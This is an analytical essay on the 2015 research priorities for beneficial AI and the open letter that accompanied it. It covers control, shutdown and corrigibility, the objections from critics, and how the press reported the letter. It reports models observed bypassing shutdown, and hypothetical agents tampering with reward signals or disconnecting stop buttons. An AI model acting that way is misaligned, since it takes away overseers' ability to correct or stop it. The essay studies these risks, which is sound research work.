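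In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubted that an agent was the right model for advanced AI. He argued that researchers had adopted this model by borrowing an idealized picture of human decision-making, while real progress was producing intelligent systems "quite unlike minds". He proposed thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. A route planner and an address reader would not compete with people for charging points. But the owner of a delivery business may still want a system that plans the route, drives it and deals with problems along the way, and that system would be an agent even if its parts were not.

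### Tests on weaker systems

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark suggest two kinds of practical research in the long-term control passage, one of which is experiments on "simple systems that display these subgoals". The coin-collecting agents that Cullen and colleagues trained are a later example, though they could delay shutdown but not hoard anything.

The other is "reliable and secure test-beds for AI systems at a variety of capability levels". A test-bed is secure if a system that misbehaves can't do harm outside it, and reliable if behaviour inside it is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere. These aims can conflict. A fenced yard with no charging points, bicycles or neighbours is a safe place to test the delivery robot, but it contains nothing for the robot to hoard or rearrange, so the test wouldn't show whether it would do so elsewhere.

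The survey also raises a more basic objection to relying on tests, which it attributes to Yudkowsky. The control problem may change in nature when AI becomes more capable than people, a shift the survey calls the "context change". A robot that can't work out where its stop button's wiring runs will pass every test of whether it tampers with the wiring. The survey concludes that researchers need deductive arguments for safety, whose conclusions follow from their premises, and that testing a proposed solution makes sense only once they have such an argument.

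The worry is reasonable, because the models that most often bypassed shutdown in the tests by Schlatter and colleagues were also the most capable, so tests of weaker models alone could have been misleading. But the conclusion is too strong, because nobody deduced how differently those models would respond to an instruction to accept shutdown. A deductive argument also depends on premises that people have to check by observation, such as the street's grip in the robot's braking proof.

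Test-beds for several levels of capability are a sensible compromise. If robots begin to reserve charging points as soon as they can plan an hour ahead, researchers can look for worse behaviour in robots that plan a day ahead. This approach won't help if the behaviour first appears in a system that no test-bed can contain because it is too capable.

### Loss of control in two earlier projects

The control passage ends with two long quotations about superintelligence and intelligence explosions, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark use to show that others had already seen a need for research. Both quotations come from projects that Eric Horvitz started. He also commented on the priorities document, so the quotations are not fully independent of it.

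As president of the AAAI, Horvitz commissioned a panel in 2008 on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Oren Etzioni, co-author of the 1994 paper on the First Law of Robotics. One of the panel's three subgroups, "Pace, Concerns, Control", examined the fears of the public and of science-fiction writers, according to Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. It did not set out to design controls.

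The priorities document quotes the panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and, after an ellipsis, its wish for more research. The ellipsis replaces the panel's scepticism about a "coming singularity" and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", which is an awkward omission in a passage about control. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also don't mention that the subgroup wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

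The panel was indeed interested in research. Horvitz and Selman report a shared view that better methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors" of complex systems would be valuable. In the terms of the 2015 research priorities, this is closer to verification than to control. Only some of the panelists recommended work on defining an intelligence explosion.

The panel's scepticism was also nearly six years old by January 2015. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for his San Juan talk, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He then said that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. Quoting Selman on this change would have supported the case for research better than the shortened quotation did.

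The other quotation is from *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), a memo for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which produces a report every five years. The memo lists 18 topics for the study, including "Loss of control of AI systems". Horvitz's sentence about losing control to superintelligences begins "Some have speculated that", but Russell, Dewey and Tegmark left out those words. They also quote a question about investing in research on "the possibility of the rise of a dangerous superintelligence". In the version on Stanford's website, the research would address "concerns about" such a rise, so they may have used an earlier draft.

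Horvitz thought that research might show the feared outcomes to be impossible, and that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Under another topic, he asked whether fear of losing control could slow or stop valuable AI research. So he wanted research partly to find out whether there was a problem, whereas Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted research to help solve one.

Both projects had also covered handovers of control between people and machines, but separately from loss of control. The AAAI panel discussed "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control" in its subgroup on shorter-term challenges. Horvitz's memo included passing control between people and automated systems in cars, planes and surgical tools under the topic of collaboration with machines. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put handovers and loss of control under the same heading, and added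 the argument about why a system might resist human control.

The Stanford study returned to the subject in AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021). Its panel wrote that the implications of losing "meaningful control" become more concerning as AI systems grow more capable and as society builds them into its infrastructure. The concern about infrastructure applies even to systems that are not superintelligent and do not resist control. For example, a town that relies on robots to deliver its medicine may be unable to keep them switched off for long, even if every robot obeys the command.

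## The balance between short-term and long-term research

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark do not say how researchers or funders should divide their effort between the short-term and long-term research described in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. The closest indication is the space they give each topic. The table shows approximate word counts, excluding citation numbers, for the four technical headings in the January 2015 text, with paragraph counts in brackets.

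| Heading | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 530 (4) | 324 (3) |
| Validity | 413 (2) | 569 (4) |
| Security | 252 (3) | 250 (2) |
| Control | 124 (2) | 668 (6) |
| Total | 1,319 (11) | 1,811 (15) |

The passage on long-term control is the longest of the eight, at more than five times the length of the shortest, which is on short-term control. All the material on shutdown is in the long-term passage. The paragraph that introduces corrigible systems has 144 words, more than the entire passage on short-term control.

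These counts are only a rough guide to what the authors thought important. Two quotations make up a quarter of the long-term control passage. Long-term control also needed more explanation, since most engineers in 2015 understood why a driver might need to take over from a car, but few had come across the idea of a machine with a reason to avoid being switched off. The short-term part is the longer of the two overall because it includes well over a page on economics and law.

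### What carries over under each heading

The discussion of verification starts with verified software in both the short-term and long-term parts. The short-term examples are the seL4 kernel and HACMS, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA that used formal methods to build highly reliable software tools from scratch. In the long term, verified software and hardware would remove the same kinds of bugs from much more capable systems as they do from current ones. If engineers also learned to combine guarantees about components, they could give some guarantees about even very large systems.

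The new long-term topic is systems that modify themselves, perhaps many times. Suppose a delivery robot may replace its own planning software only if it can prove that the new planner is safe. If the new planner just has a lower speed limit, the robot can check the braking distances directly. But if the new planner will also act on whatever it can prove to be safe, and can find proofs that the old one can't foresee, the old planner needs a general assurance that whatever the new one proves is true.

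If both planners use the same system of logic, the old planner needs this assurance about its own logic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents. A consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true. A system that did prove this would be inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a planner that never brakes is safe. The old planner could verify a new one that uses a weaker logic, but the robot's logic would then get weaker with every replacement, until it could prove very little. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that it is unclear whether anyone can overcome this problem, or whether other methods of similar strength would run into it too.

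Validity changes less between short-term and long-term research. In the short-term example, a vacuum cleaner exploits a badly chosen measure of success by dumping its dirt and cleaning it up again. More sophisticated agents have more ways to exploit the same fault. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* expects them to manipulate their reward signals or take direct control of them, as a cleverer vacuum cleaner might by tampering with its dirt counter.

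Short-term security concerns flaws that outsiders exploit, such as Heartbleed and the Bash bug, two software vulnerabilities that were recent news in January 2015. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites DARPA's SAFE programme, which aimed to prevent such flaws by designing hardware and software together, and suggests using machine learning to detect intrusions and analyse malware. In the long-term passage, the AI system itself becomes a possible attacker, and containers are one defence. Some of the same tools help with both problems. An operating system without exploitable bugs keeps thieves out of the delivery robot, and it also gives the robot's own software, which is already inside, fewer ways out of a test network.

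Control changes most between the short-term and long-term research. In the short-term passage, the main difficulty is that people may be inattentive, overloaded or too slow, so an earlier alarm can help, as it would with a drowsy driver. In the long term, a robot might disconnect its own stop button, and an earlier alarm would not help even an alert operator to stop it.

One test of whether the repeated headings reflect a real continuity is whether progress on the short-term problem would help with the long-term one. It often would for verification and security, but only partly for control. Short-term work on control remains necessary because even a robot that accepts every stop command is dangerous if its operator is asleep. However, better handovers do little about a machine that resists human control, so the shared heading makes the two control problems look more continuous than they are.

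Others have seen more continuity between short-term and long-term research. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, describes watching researchers at four White House symposia insist on discussing only short-term issues. But when they discussed their own work, they raised control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced AI. In the interview that follows, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, says that Bostrom's scenarios are roughly what happens when ordinary machine learning faults occur in a system more powerful than people. One of these faults is harm caused as a side effect of pursuing another goal, which Baum (2016) also treated as a problem for both present and future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found that dividing the field into near-term and existential problems may oversimplify it.

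Amodei's argument is convincing for side effects and badly chosen rewards, which are mostly validity problems. It is less convincing for shutdown, because a weak system may be unable to resist being shut down, whatever its objective.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark covered both short-term and long-term research, and so at least avoided a narrower view of the subject that later became common. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), people often define AI safety as dealing only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Under that definition, the problem of a driver who needs ten seconds to take over from a car would hardly count as AI safety.

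### The argument from a non-negligible probability

The long-term part opens with an argument for doing such research at all. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs:

1. Some researchers are trying to build AI that learns as broadly as people do and outperforms them at most cognitive tasks.
2. The probability that they will succeed in the foreseeable future is not negligible.
3. Success would have a major impact on society.
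4. Extra research now could help to make that impact beneficial.
5. A non-negligible probability is enough to justify a modest investment.
6. A modest investment in the extra research is therefore justified.

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* supports the second premise by citing the poor record of confident dismissals. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and in 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". The published version adds that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Rutherford spoke. Russell had already used the story in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), two months before the open letter. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that advanced AI was centuries away, and Russell replied that a breakthrough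 sometimes comes within hours of an expert calling it "impossible".

Rutherford is the better example, because no person has yet travelled to another planet, although probes have. Woolley looks more clearly wrong if he meant space travel in general, as the newspaper headline in the bibliography suggests, because the first satellite went up less than two years later.

Two well-chosen examples of experts wrongly dismissing something also don't show how often such dismissals are wrong. And AI has a long record of overly optimistic predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But the argument holds even if experts are rarely wrong when they dismiss something. If just one confident dismissal in twenty is wrong, then advanced AI still has a 5% chance after being confidently dismissed, which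 is hardly negligible.

The fifth premise rests on a comparison with home insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably never burn down. Suppose a house is worth €300,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is €300, so a premium of about that much is reasonable for a policy that pays out if the house burns.

Research is not guaranteed to reduce the risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster from advanced AI that would cost €1 trillion, and a research programme costs €10 million. If the programme removes a hundredth of the risk, lowering it from 5% to 4.95%, its expected benefit is 0.0005 × €1 trillion = €500 million, an excellent return. If it removes only a millionth of the risk, the expected benefit is €50,000 and the money is mostly wasted, although the initial probability of disaster is the same in both cases. The case for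 funding the research therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, which the paper supports mainly by listing things that researchers could try.

The comparison is also weak because a house fire is a harm, whereas the probability in the second premise is that AI research succeeds. The argument therefore also needs some chance that success turns out badly, which *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* discusses only afterwards, under validity and control. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, who had commented on a draft of the document, later doubted this part of the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), he found it unlikely that a system could be so primitive that it pursues one arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, yet so advanced that it outwits all of humanity.

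Two years later, Russell answered this kind of doubt in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that becoming better at reaching a goal doesn't improve the goal itself. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. This reply supports a nonzero chance of harm, which is all the argument requires, but it doesn't show that harm is likely.

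Even if every premise is true, the argument supports only some spending on long-term research. A funder could not use it to decide how to divide a fixed budget between short-term problems, such as robots that skid on ice, and long-term ones, such as robots that disconnect their stop buttons.

### The objection that long-term work was premature

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the best-known person to hold this view. In an early 2015 interview, available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared work on preventing AI from turning evil to work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might face that problem in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Fortune (2016) reported him as saying that he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

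Russell replied that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought Ng's comparison was wrong, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

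The asteroid analogy is a good answer to the claim that a distant problem can wait. But Ng also said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, which amounts to rejecting the fourth premise. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and the physics of deflecting it, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what advanced AI would look like. A better reply to Ng on this point is that some people had already started, since *Corrigibility* contained theorems about shutdown three months before the open letter. But those theorems were about agents with explicit utility functions, and developers went on to build a different kind of system, so Ng had a point about the difficulty of preparing for machines that don't exist yet.

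Amodei took a position between the two. He told Baum that he was glad somebody was thinking about extreme scenarios, but that he preferred problems he could test on existing systems, because guessing, testing and correcting had usually worked well in science. He hoped that solving these problems would eventually help with the long-term ones. In 2016 he and his colleagues published a list of such problems. Even Oren Etzioni, who had been Weld's co-author in 1994 and was by then a prominent critic of fears about advanced AI, approved of it. Amodei thought that such critics objected mainly to vagueness, and the list gave them problems that a researcher could write a paper on.

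### The objection that it distracts from present harms

Some critics thought long-term work was harmful as well as premature. Ng, whose main worry was lost jobs, wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that fears of killer AI were leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a different version of the argument in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, two months before the open letter. He imagined cheap, 3-D-printed drones that kill people at random, and argued that it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system send them out. In his view, the problem is the drones, and talk of AI lets people avoid the political question of how to keep them from spreading. He is right that the drones are a problem, but who sends them matters when somebody tries to stop the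 attacks, because a program that copies itself to other computers is harder to catch than a teenager.

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, complained in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars while developers were building sexism and racism into systems already in use. In October 2016, Crawford and Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of deployed systems. One of their examples was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the training data rarely showed them going on to need more care.

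This example is a failure of validity in the priorities document's terms, because the program met its formal requirement and did something nobody wanted. But Crawford's complaint about discrimination exposes a gap. Although the January 2015 text calls its examples incomplete, it lists no research on biased decisions about loans, bail or jobs. It mentions race once, in a sentence on how automation may widen differences in income.

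Calo later put the objection in terms of opportunity cost. He accepted that even a remote chance of disaster deserves some thought, which is close to the home insurance argument, and said that deciding how much attention to give it is a difficult policy question. His disagreement with Russell, Dewey and Tegmark was therefore about how much long-term work to do, which their argument leaves open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends the point beyond AI. If the case for existential risk from AI is weaker than its supporters believe, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better uses of money.

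There is little evidence that long-term concerns crowd out present ones. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about present harms or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants still worried more about present problems such as bias and lost jobs. The experiments provide good evidence about public concern but little about how researchers spend their time or funders spend their money, which was what Ng, Crawford and Calo complained about.

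Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the objection into premises and find most of the links between them unsupported. For example, critics say that talk of existential risk drives investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and some of the new money could pay for work on current harms. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. The paper's reasoning is sound, but a researcher who spends a year on Gödel's theorem can't spend the same year on hospital software, so a lack of evidence for crowding out doesn't show that none happens.

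### The split seen from December 2026

Events have not followed the order that the two parts suggest. The short-term part covers systems in use or close to it, and resistance to shutdown now belongs there because Schlatter and colleagues observed it in publicly available models. Short-term control is also far from finished, since governments were still arguing about human control of weapons in November 2026.

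Machine-checked proofs were still rare enough in 2015 for seL4 to stand out, but they are now routine. OpenAI's November 2026 proof of how fast a computer can calculate a Fourier transform, for instance, has a machine-checked version. These proofs are about mathematics or ordinary programs, and it is still hard to state what a delivery robot should do on a real street. The obstacle from Gödel's theorem has mattered less than one might have expected in 2015, because developers decide whether to release a new model by testing it rather than by having the old model prove that the new one is safe. The obstacle would return if developers wanted the stronger assurance of a proof.

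AI-assisted attacks are also routine. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in them since September, but said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all it had seen. This supports the short-term advice about removing bugs. There is less support for a remark in the long-term passage, where Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that, from a cryptographic point of view, defenders seemed to have the advantage over attackers. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newest US standards.

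The part of Ng's objection that depended on timing is much weaker now. In November 2026 the forecasters of the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Even if they are wrong by several years, the probability of such AI is still far from negligible. If they are right, researchers who began in January 2015 will have had about twelve years to prepare, which is not long for a problem whose best-developed solution at the time had known flaws. The forecast doesn't resolve Crawford and Calo's objection, because biased software can harm people before more capable systems arrive, however soon that is.

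Dividing research on control into short-term and long-term work was bound to become outdated as AI improved. A division by whether the machine cooperates would have lasted longer. An operator who gets too many requests for help from 20 obedient robots needs better alarms and fewer interruptions, whether in 2015 or 2026. If a robot's objectives give it a reason to disconnect its stop button, those objectives have to change.

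## How signatories read the document

Everyone who signed the open letter endorsed one sentence about how AI systems should behave: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Shutdown and human control come up only in the attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. The word "control" occurs in the letter just once, in "control theory," the name of an engineering field that had come to share methods with AI.

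A signatory could still read the sentence as covering shutdown. An operator who presses a delivery robot's stop button wants the robot to stop, so a robot that does what people want will stop. But a robot whose objective is so good that nobody ever needs to stop it also does what people want. People worried about control and people worried about validity could therefore both sign while interpreting the sentence differently.

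The signatories mainly claimed that the attachment gave "many examples" of research that could help society benefit from AI. Someone can believe that and still think some of the examples are poor. They can also support research on shutdown without accepting that a capable system would resist it, since they may want experiments to settle the question.

Signatures are therefore weak evidence of what people thought about shutdown. Suppose 20% of AI researchers accepted the shutdown argument, 90% of them would sign the letter, and 80% of the others would sign too. Of every 100 researchers, 18 would accept the argument and sign, and 64 would sign without accepting it. So 18 of the 82 signatories, or 22%, would accept the argument, hardly more than the 20% of all researchers. If the letter had included the shutdown argument and only 5% of the others had signed, there would have been 22 signatories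 instead of 82, but 18 of them, or 82%, would have accepted the argument.

### Cited authors among the signatories

The editor of *AI Magazine* printed about 110 of the earliest signatures beneath the letter, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Many of these signatories had written the works that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cite on long-term control.

| Passage | Individual authors cited | Among the early signatories |
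|---|---|---|
| Short-term control | 6 | None |
| Long-term control | 16 | 11: Armstrong, Bostrom, Fallenstein, Hibbard, Horvitz, Omohundro, Selman, Shanahan, Soares, Wissner-Gross and Yudkowsky |

The five missing from the second row are the philosopher David Chalmers, Wissner-Gross's co-author Freer, and the three planning researchers who wrote about stabilization. Any of these five, or of the six human-factors and control researchers in the first row, may have signed later. All seventeen people whom Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thank by name for feedback are on the early list. Four of them (Hibbard, Horvitz, Selman and Shanahan) commented on a text that cites their own work on long-term control.

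These eleven people held different views. Horvitz and Selman appear in the passage because of a panel that doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, and Hibbard had objected to talk of AI "drives". The claim that a capable system will try to avoid shutdown rests mainly on work by Omohundro and Bostrom and on the four-author paper *Corrigibility*. Five of these six writers worked at either MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey also worked.

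The paragraph on shutdown expressed the view of a small and closely connected group. Russell's support gave the view a much more prominent advocate, but the group's signatures are not further evidence for it, because its members already held that view. The letter did not ask sceptics of the argument to concede anything, so a sceptic's signature is less informative than it would otherwise have been.

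### Five risks, with loss of control kept apart

In October 2015, *Communications of the ACM* published *Rise of Concerns About AI* by Dietterich and Horvitz, two signatories near the top of the list. The article describes five risks that AI researchers should worry about, which correspond closely to the short-term half of the priorities document.

| Risk | Example or evidence they give | Nearest part of the priorities document |
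|---|---|---|
| Bugs | Software errors that have caused deaths | Verification |
| Cyberattacks | An adversary tampers with the data a system learns from | Security |
| "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible drives at 125 mph | Validity |
| Shared autonomy | A pilot takes over from an autopilot without understanding the situation | Short-term control |
| Socioeconomic effects | Median wages fall behind economic output per person | Economics |

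Dietterich and Horvitz discuss loss of control separately from the five near-term risks, which they introduce with the words "More importantly". They write that computer scientists must keep investigating possible loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judge the risk "to be very small and far in the future". Towards the end they ask for deeper study of how superintelligence or anything else might lead to "even temporary losses of control", and for safety practices if that study finds a significant risk.

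They also describe how people could lose control of a system without it resisting. An autonomous system "would not need to be particularly intelligent" to be dangerous if it had access to weapons, financial markets or equipment for making biologically active molecules, with no careful human oversight and no failsafe. This usefully adds to the long-term passage of the priorities document, which emphasizes very general and capable systems.

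They discuss correction under the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", writing that AI systems must know when to stop and "ask for directions", and must "always be open for feedback". The two requirements cover different cases. A delivery robot that is unsure whether a street is icy can ask its operator. If it is confident but wrong that the street is dry, it won't ask, so the operator has to be able to interrupt it.

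Dietterich and Horvitz say that a system must always be open for feedback, which is close to the priorities document's definition of a corrigible system. However, they do not explain why a system might fail to meet this requirement, so an engineer who followed their advice could give a robot a feedback channel and consider the job done. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explain that the robot's task may give it a reason to close the channel.

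The name of the risk is also a little odd, because Dietterich and Horvitz use it for cases where people give a machine bad instructions. In the old story, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot stop it. His instruction was good until the tub was full, but he had no command to stop the broom.

### Were they playing down long-term risk?

Dietterich and Horvitz had published an earlier version as a guest post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in January, three days after the date on the priorities document's PDF. In it they wrote that AI doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". A reader on the forum LessWrong quoted this remark in a post now titled *(misleading title removed)* and accused the two of playing down the danger to human survival. The reader thought they had ignored the possibility that superintelligence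 makes control a different kind of problem, and suspected they didn't expect superintelligence at all.

A commenter with the username jsteinhardt, presumably the signatory Jacob Steinhardt, objected that the quotation stopped mid-paragraph and gave a false impression of the article. He asked for a new title, which explains the present one. Another participant pointed out that both men were among the first to sign the open letter, and took them to be telling the public not to panic because researchers were working on safety. The original poster replied that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on control of superintelligence.

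A commenter then asked whether the poster could find the phrase in the article that matched an open problem Soares had presented at a workshop Dietterich attended. The commenter didn't quote the phrase, but it was very probably "always be open for feedback", because Soares and his co-authors wrote *Corrigibility* for that workshop. If so, at least one reader in early 2015 already thought Dietterich and Horvitz were endorsing corrigibility in plainer language.

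The critic was right about how likely Dietterich and Horvitz thought the danger was, and right that they didn't discuss why a system might resist control. The accusation is much weaker against their October article, where they dropped the science-fiction remark and explicitly requested research on loss of control. In January they had listed three important risks and mentioned difficult handovers between people and machines in passing. In October they listed shared autonomy and socioeconomic effects as separate risks.

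Dietterich remained skeptical of an intelligence explosion. In a video for Communications of the ACM, he said there was "no reason to expect" a threshold beyond which AI systems would suddenly become much more intelligent. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), he mocked the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, as if researchers were piling up a substance called "Smartonium". He also told Oregon State University, his employer, that self-aware machines bent on exterminating people were more science fiction than fact, and that the biggest risk was algorithms that "may not always work".

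None of this contradicts the paragraph on shutdown, which assumes neither self-awareness nor a sudden leap in ability. Dietterich also wanted systems that stay safe when their AI components make mistakes, and a dependable stop button is one way to keep them safe.

Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, set out his own position later in 2015 in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He hoped that other researchers would write down their views as well. The paper has three main parts, on "ordinary engineering", "extraordinary engineering", and "long-term goals, near-term research", and none is specifically about control. The first two titles separate problems by the kind of engineering they call for, whereas Russell, Dewey and Tegmark separate them by how far off the systems are.

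Steinhardt's definitions also cover systems between the short-term and long-term ones, which the priorities document has little on. He calls AI "advanced" if it can do more complex and more general tasks than the AI of 2015, and "highly capable" if it outperforms people in all or nearly all fields. A program that ran a whole delivery company, hiring drivers and negotiating rents, would be advanced without being highly capable. It could easily foresee that its owner was about to replace it. Systems like this are thus a natural place to look for early resistance to shutdown.

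### What other signatories said about the letter

Selman said more publicly than any other signatory. According to Ju's *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research* (2015), he and his colleague Carla Gomes helped write the letter. In an interview for Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he complained that the press always chose the extreme story of AI taking over. He said that was one thing a person could worry about, "but it's not that big of a worry for us".

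He did want research to ensure that systems with high-level goals don't achieve them in ways "dramatically different than you could anticipate". That concern falls under validity, as does the example of the vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt. He thought superintelligence was a subject for "a few people", and compared them to physicists who calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster. Months later he told Ju that AI's effect on jobs was a nearer and perhaps under-analysed problem.

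Selman doubted that a system could improve itself explosively, because extra computing power often adds little capability. Suppose a planner has to check every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices. Ten more choices multiply the number of combinations by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more choices. This is a reasonable argument against assuming rapid self-improvement, but it has little bearing on shutdown, since a robot deciding whether to disable its stop button may have only two options to compare.

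At the San Juan conference, Selman had told fellow researchers that a good fraction of the field now took these long-term questions more seriously. The two statements are consistent if he thought a small group should study superintelligence but the public shouldn't worry about it. But they show how much a signatory's emphasis could depend on the audience.

Some signatories were concerned about the reputation of AI research. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Popular Science that the organizers had wanted to show that AI researchers were "responsible people". She was alarmed that the news focused almost exclusively on superintelligence, though she later did technical work on why trained systems might avoid shutdown. Rossi told New Scientist that everybody should know that researchers were thinking seriously about the ethical issues.

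Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales wrote mostly about near-term issues in *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, published in The Conversation. He discussed prosperity for people who lose their jobs and a possible ban on autonomous weapons. His one example from the long-term half of the attachment was verification. He thought AI that might threaten society was "likely still some way off", and joked that for the last 30 or 40 years researchers had been saying it was 30 or 40 years away.

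In *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*, Cecilia Tilli (2015) summed up the letter as three claims: researchers are trying to build intelligent agents, progress is fast and could do great good, and such power calls for great care. Her summary is faithful to the letter, except that she described the aim as agents at or above human level, a comparison that does not appear in the letter. She did not stress control, although she worked at the Future of Humanity Institute alongside Bostrom, Armstrong and Dewey.

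Others read more into the letter. A writer for the website io9 who had signed it, probably contributing editor George Dvorsky, wrote in Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* that the signatories wanted "responsible oversight", not a ban. But the letter recommends research and contains nothing about oversight. A post about the letter from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH is closer to the attachment. It lists "how to design AI so that we can understand it and control it" among today's challenges, but puts human-level AI decades or even centuries away. It adds that if engineers can't be perfectly confident that a system will do what people want, they need to find limits that guarantee safe actions. This argument for working on control early doesn't depend on superintelligence being near.

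Musk was gloomier than any of them. When he announced a $10 million donation for research a few days after the letter came out, he said it was "not clear" whether people could recover from some of the possible outcomes. The priorities document's question for control was "can I fix it?", and Musk worried that the answer might be no for civilization as a whole. He did not talk about stop buttons or machines that resist correction.

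The most direct statement about control from any group of signatories predates the letter. In a 2014 newspaper article, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that the long-term impact of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) quotes the sentence and notes that all four later signed the letter. Two of the four drafted the priorities document, so this statement, too, is better evidence of where the control passage came from than of how other people received it.

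### Press reports of uncontrollable machines

Many journalists reported the letter as a warning about machines that nobody could control. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, wrote for CNET that the signatories were pledging to coordinate progress so that AI would not "grow beyond humanity's control", but they had made no such pledge. The BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for more research. IFLScience described a call for caution so that intelligent machines "do not run beyond our control", under a picture with a caption about terminators. Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn* described AI as a threat to society "if it were uncontrolled".

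The news agency AFP, in *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), listed "losing control of AI systems so that they no longer align with human wishes" among the concerns in the letter. The concern is actually in the attachment, which quotes Horvitz's memo for Stanford, and AFP reversed the order of events. Horvitz described people losing control because superintelligences had arisen that did not act as people wished, whereas in AFP's version the machines stop following human wishes because people have lost control. The difference affects what an engineer would work on first, which would be the machine's objectives under Horvitz's version and the controls under AFP's.

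The Verge used the attachment more directly. *Elon Musk and scientists agree* (2015) reports in its subheading that the signatories warned that people need to keep "meaningful control", and it explains "robust" AI as AI that people understand and can control in this way. The attachment's phrase is "meaningful human control", and control is only one of its four headings for robust AI. The Verge also reported a need for researchers to have "full control over their creations", which is a much stronger demand. A driver who can stop a self-driving car in time has meaningful control of it without choosing every turn of the wheel.

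ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* misstates the aim as getting robots to "do just what we tell them to". The letter's wording is "what we want them to do", and validity is about the difference between the two. The vacuum cleaner, for example, does what its owner told it to do but not what its owner wanted.

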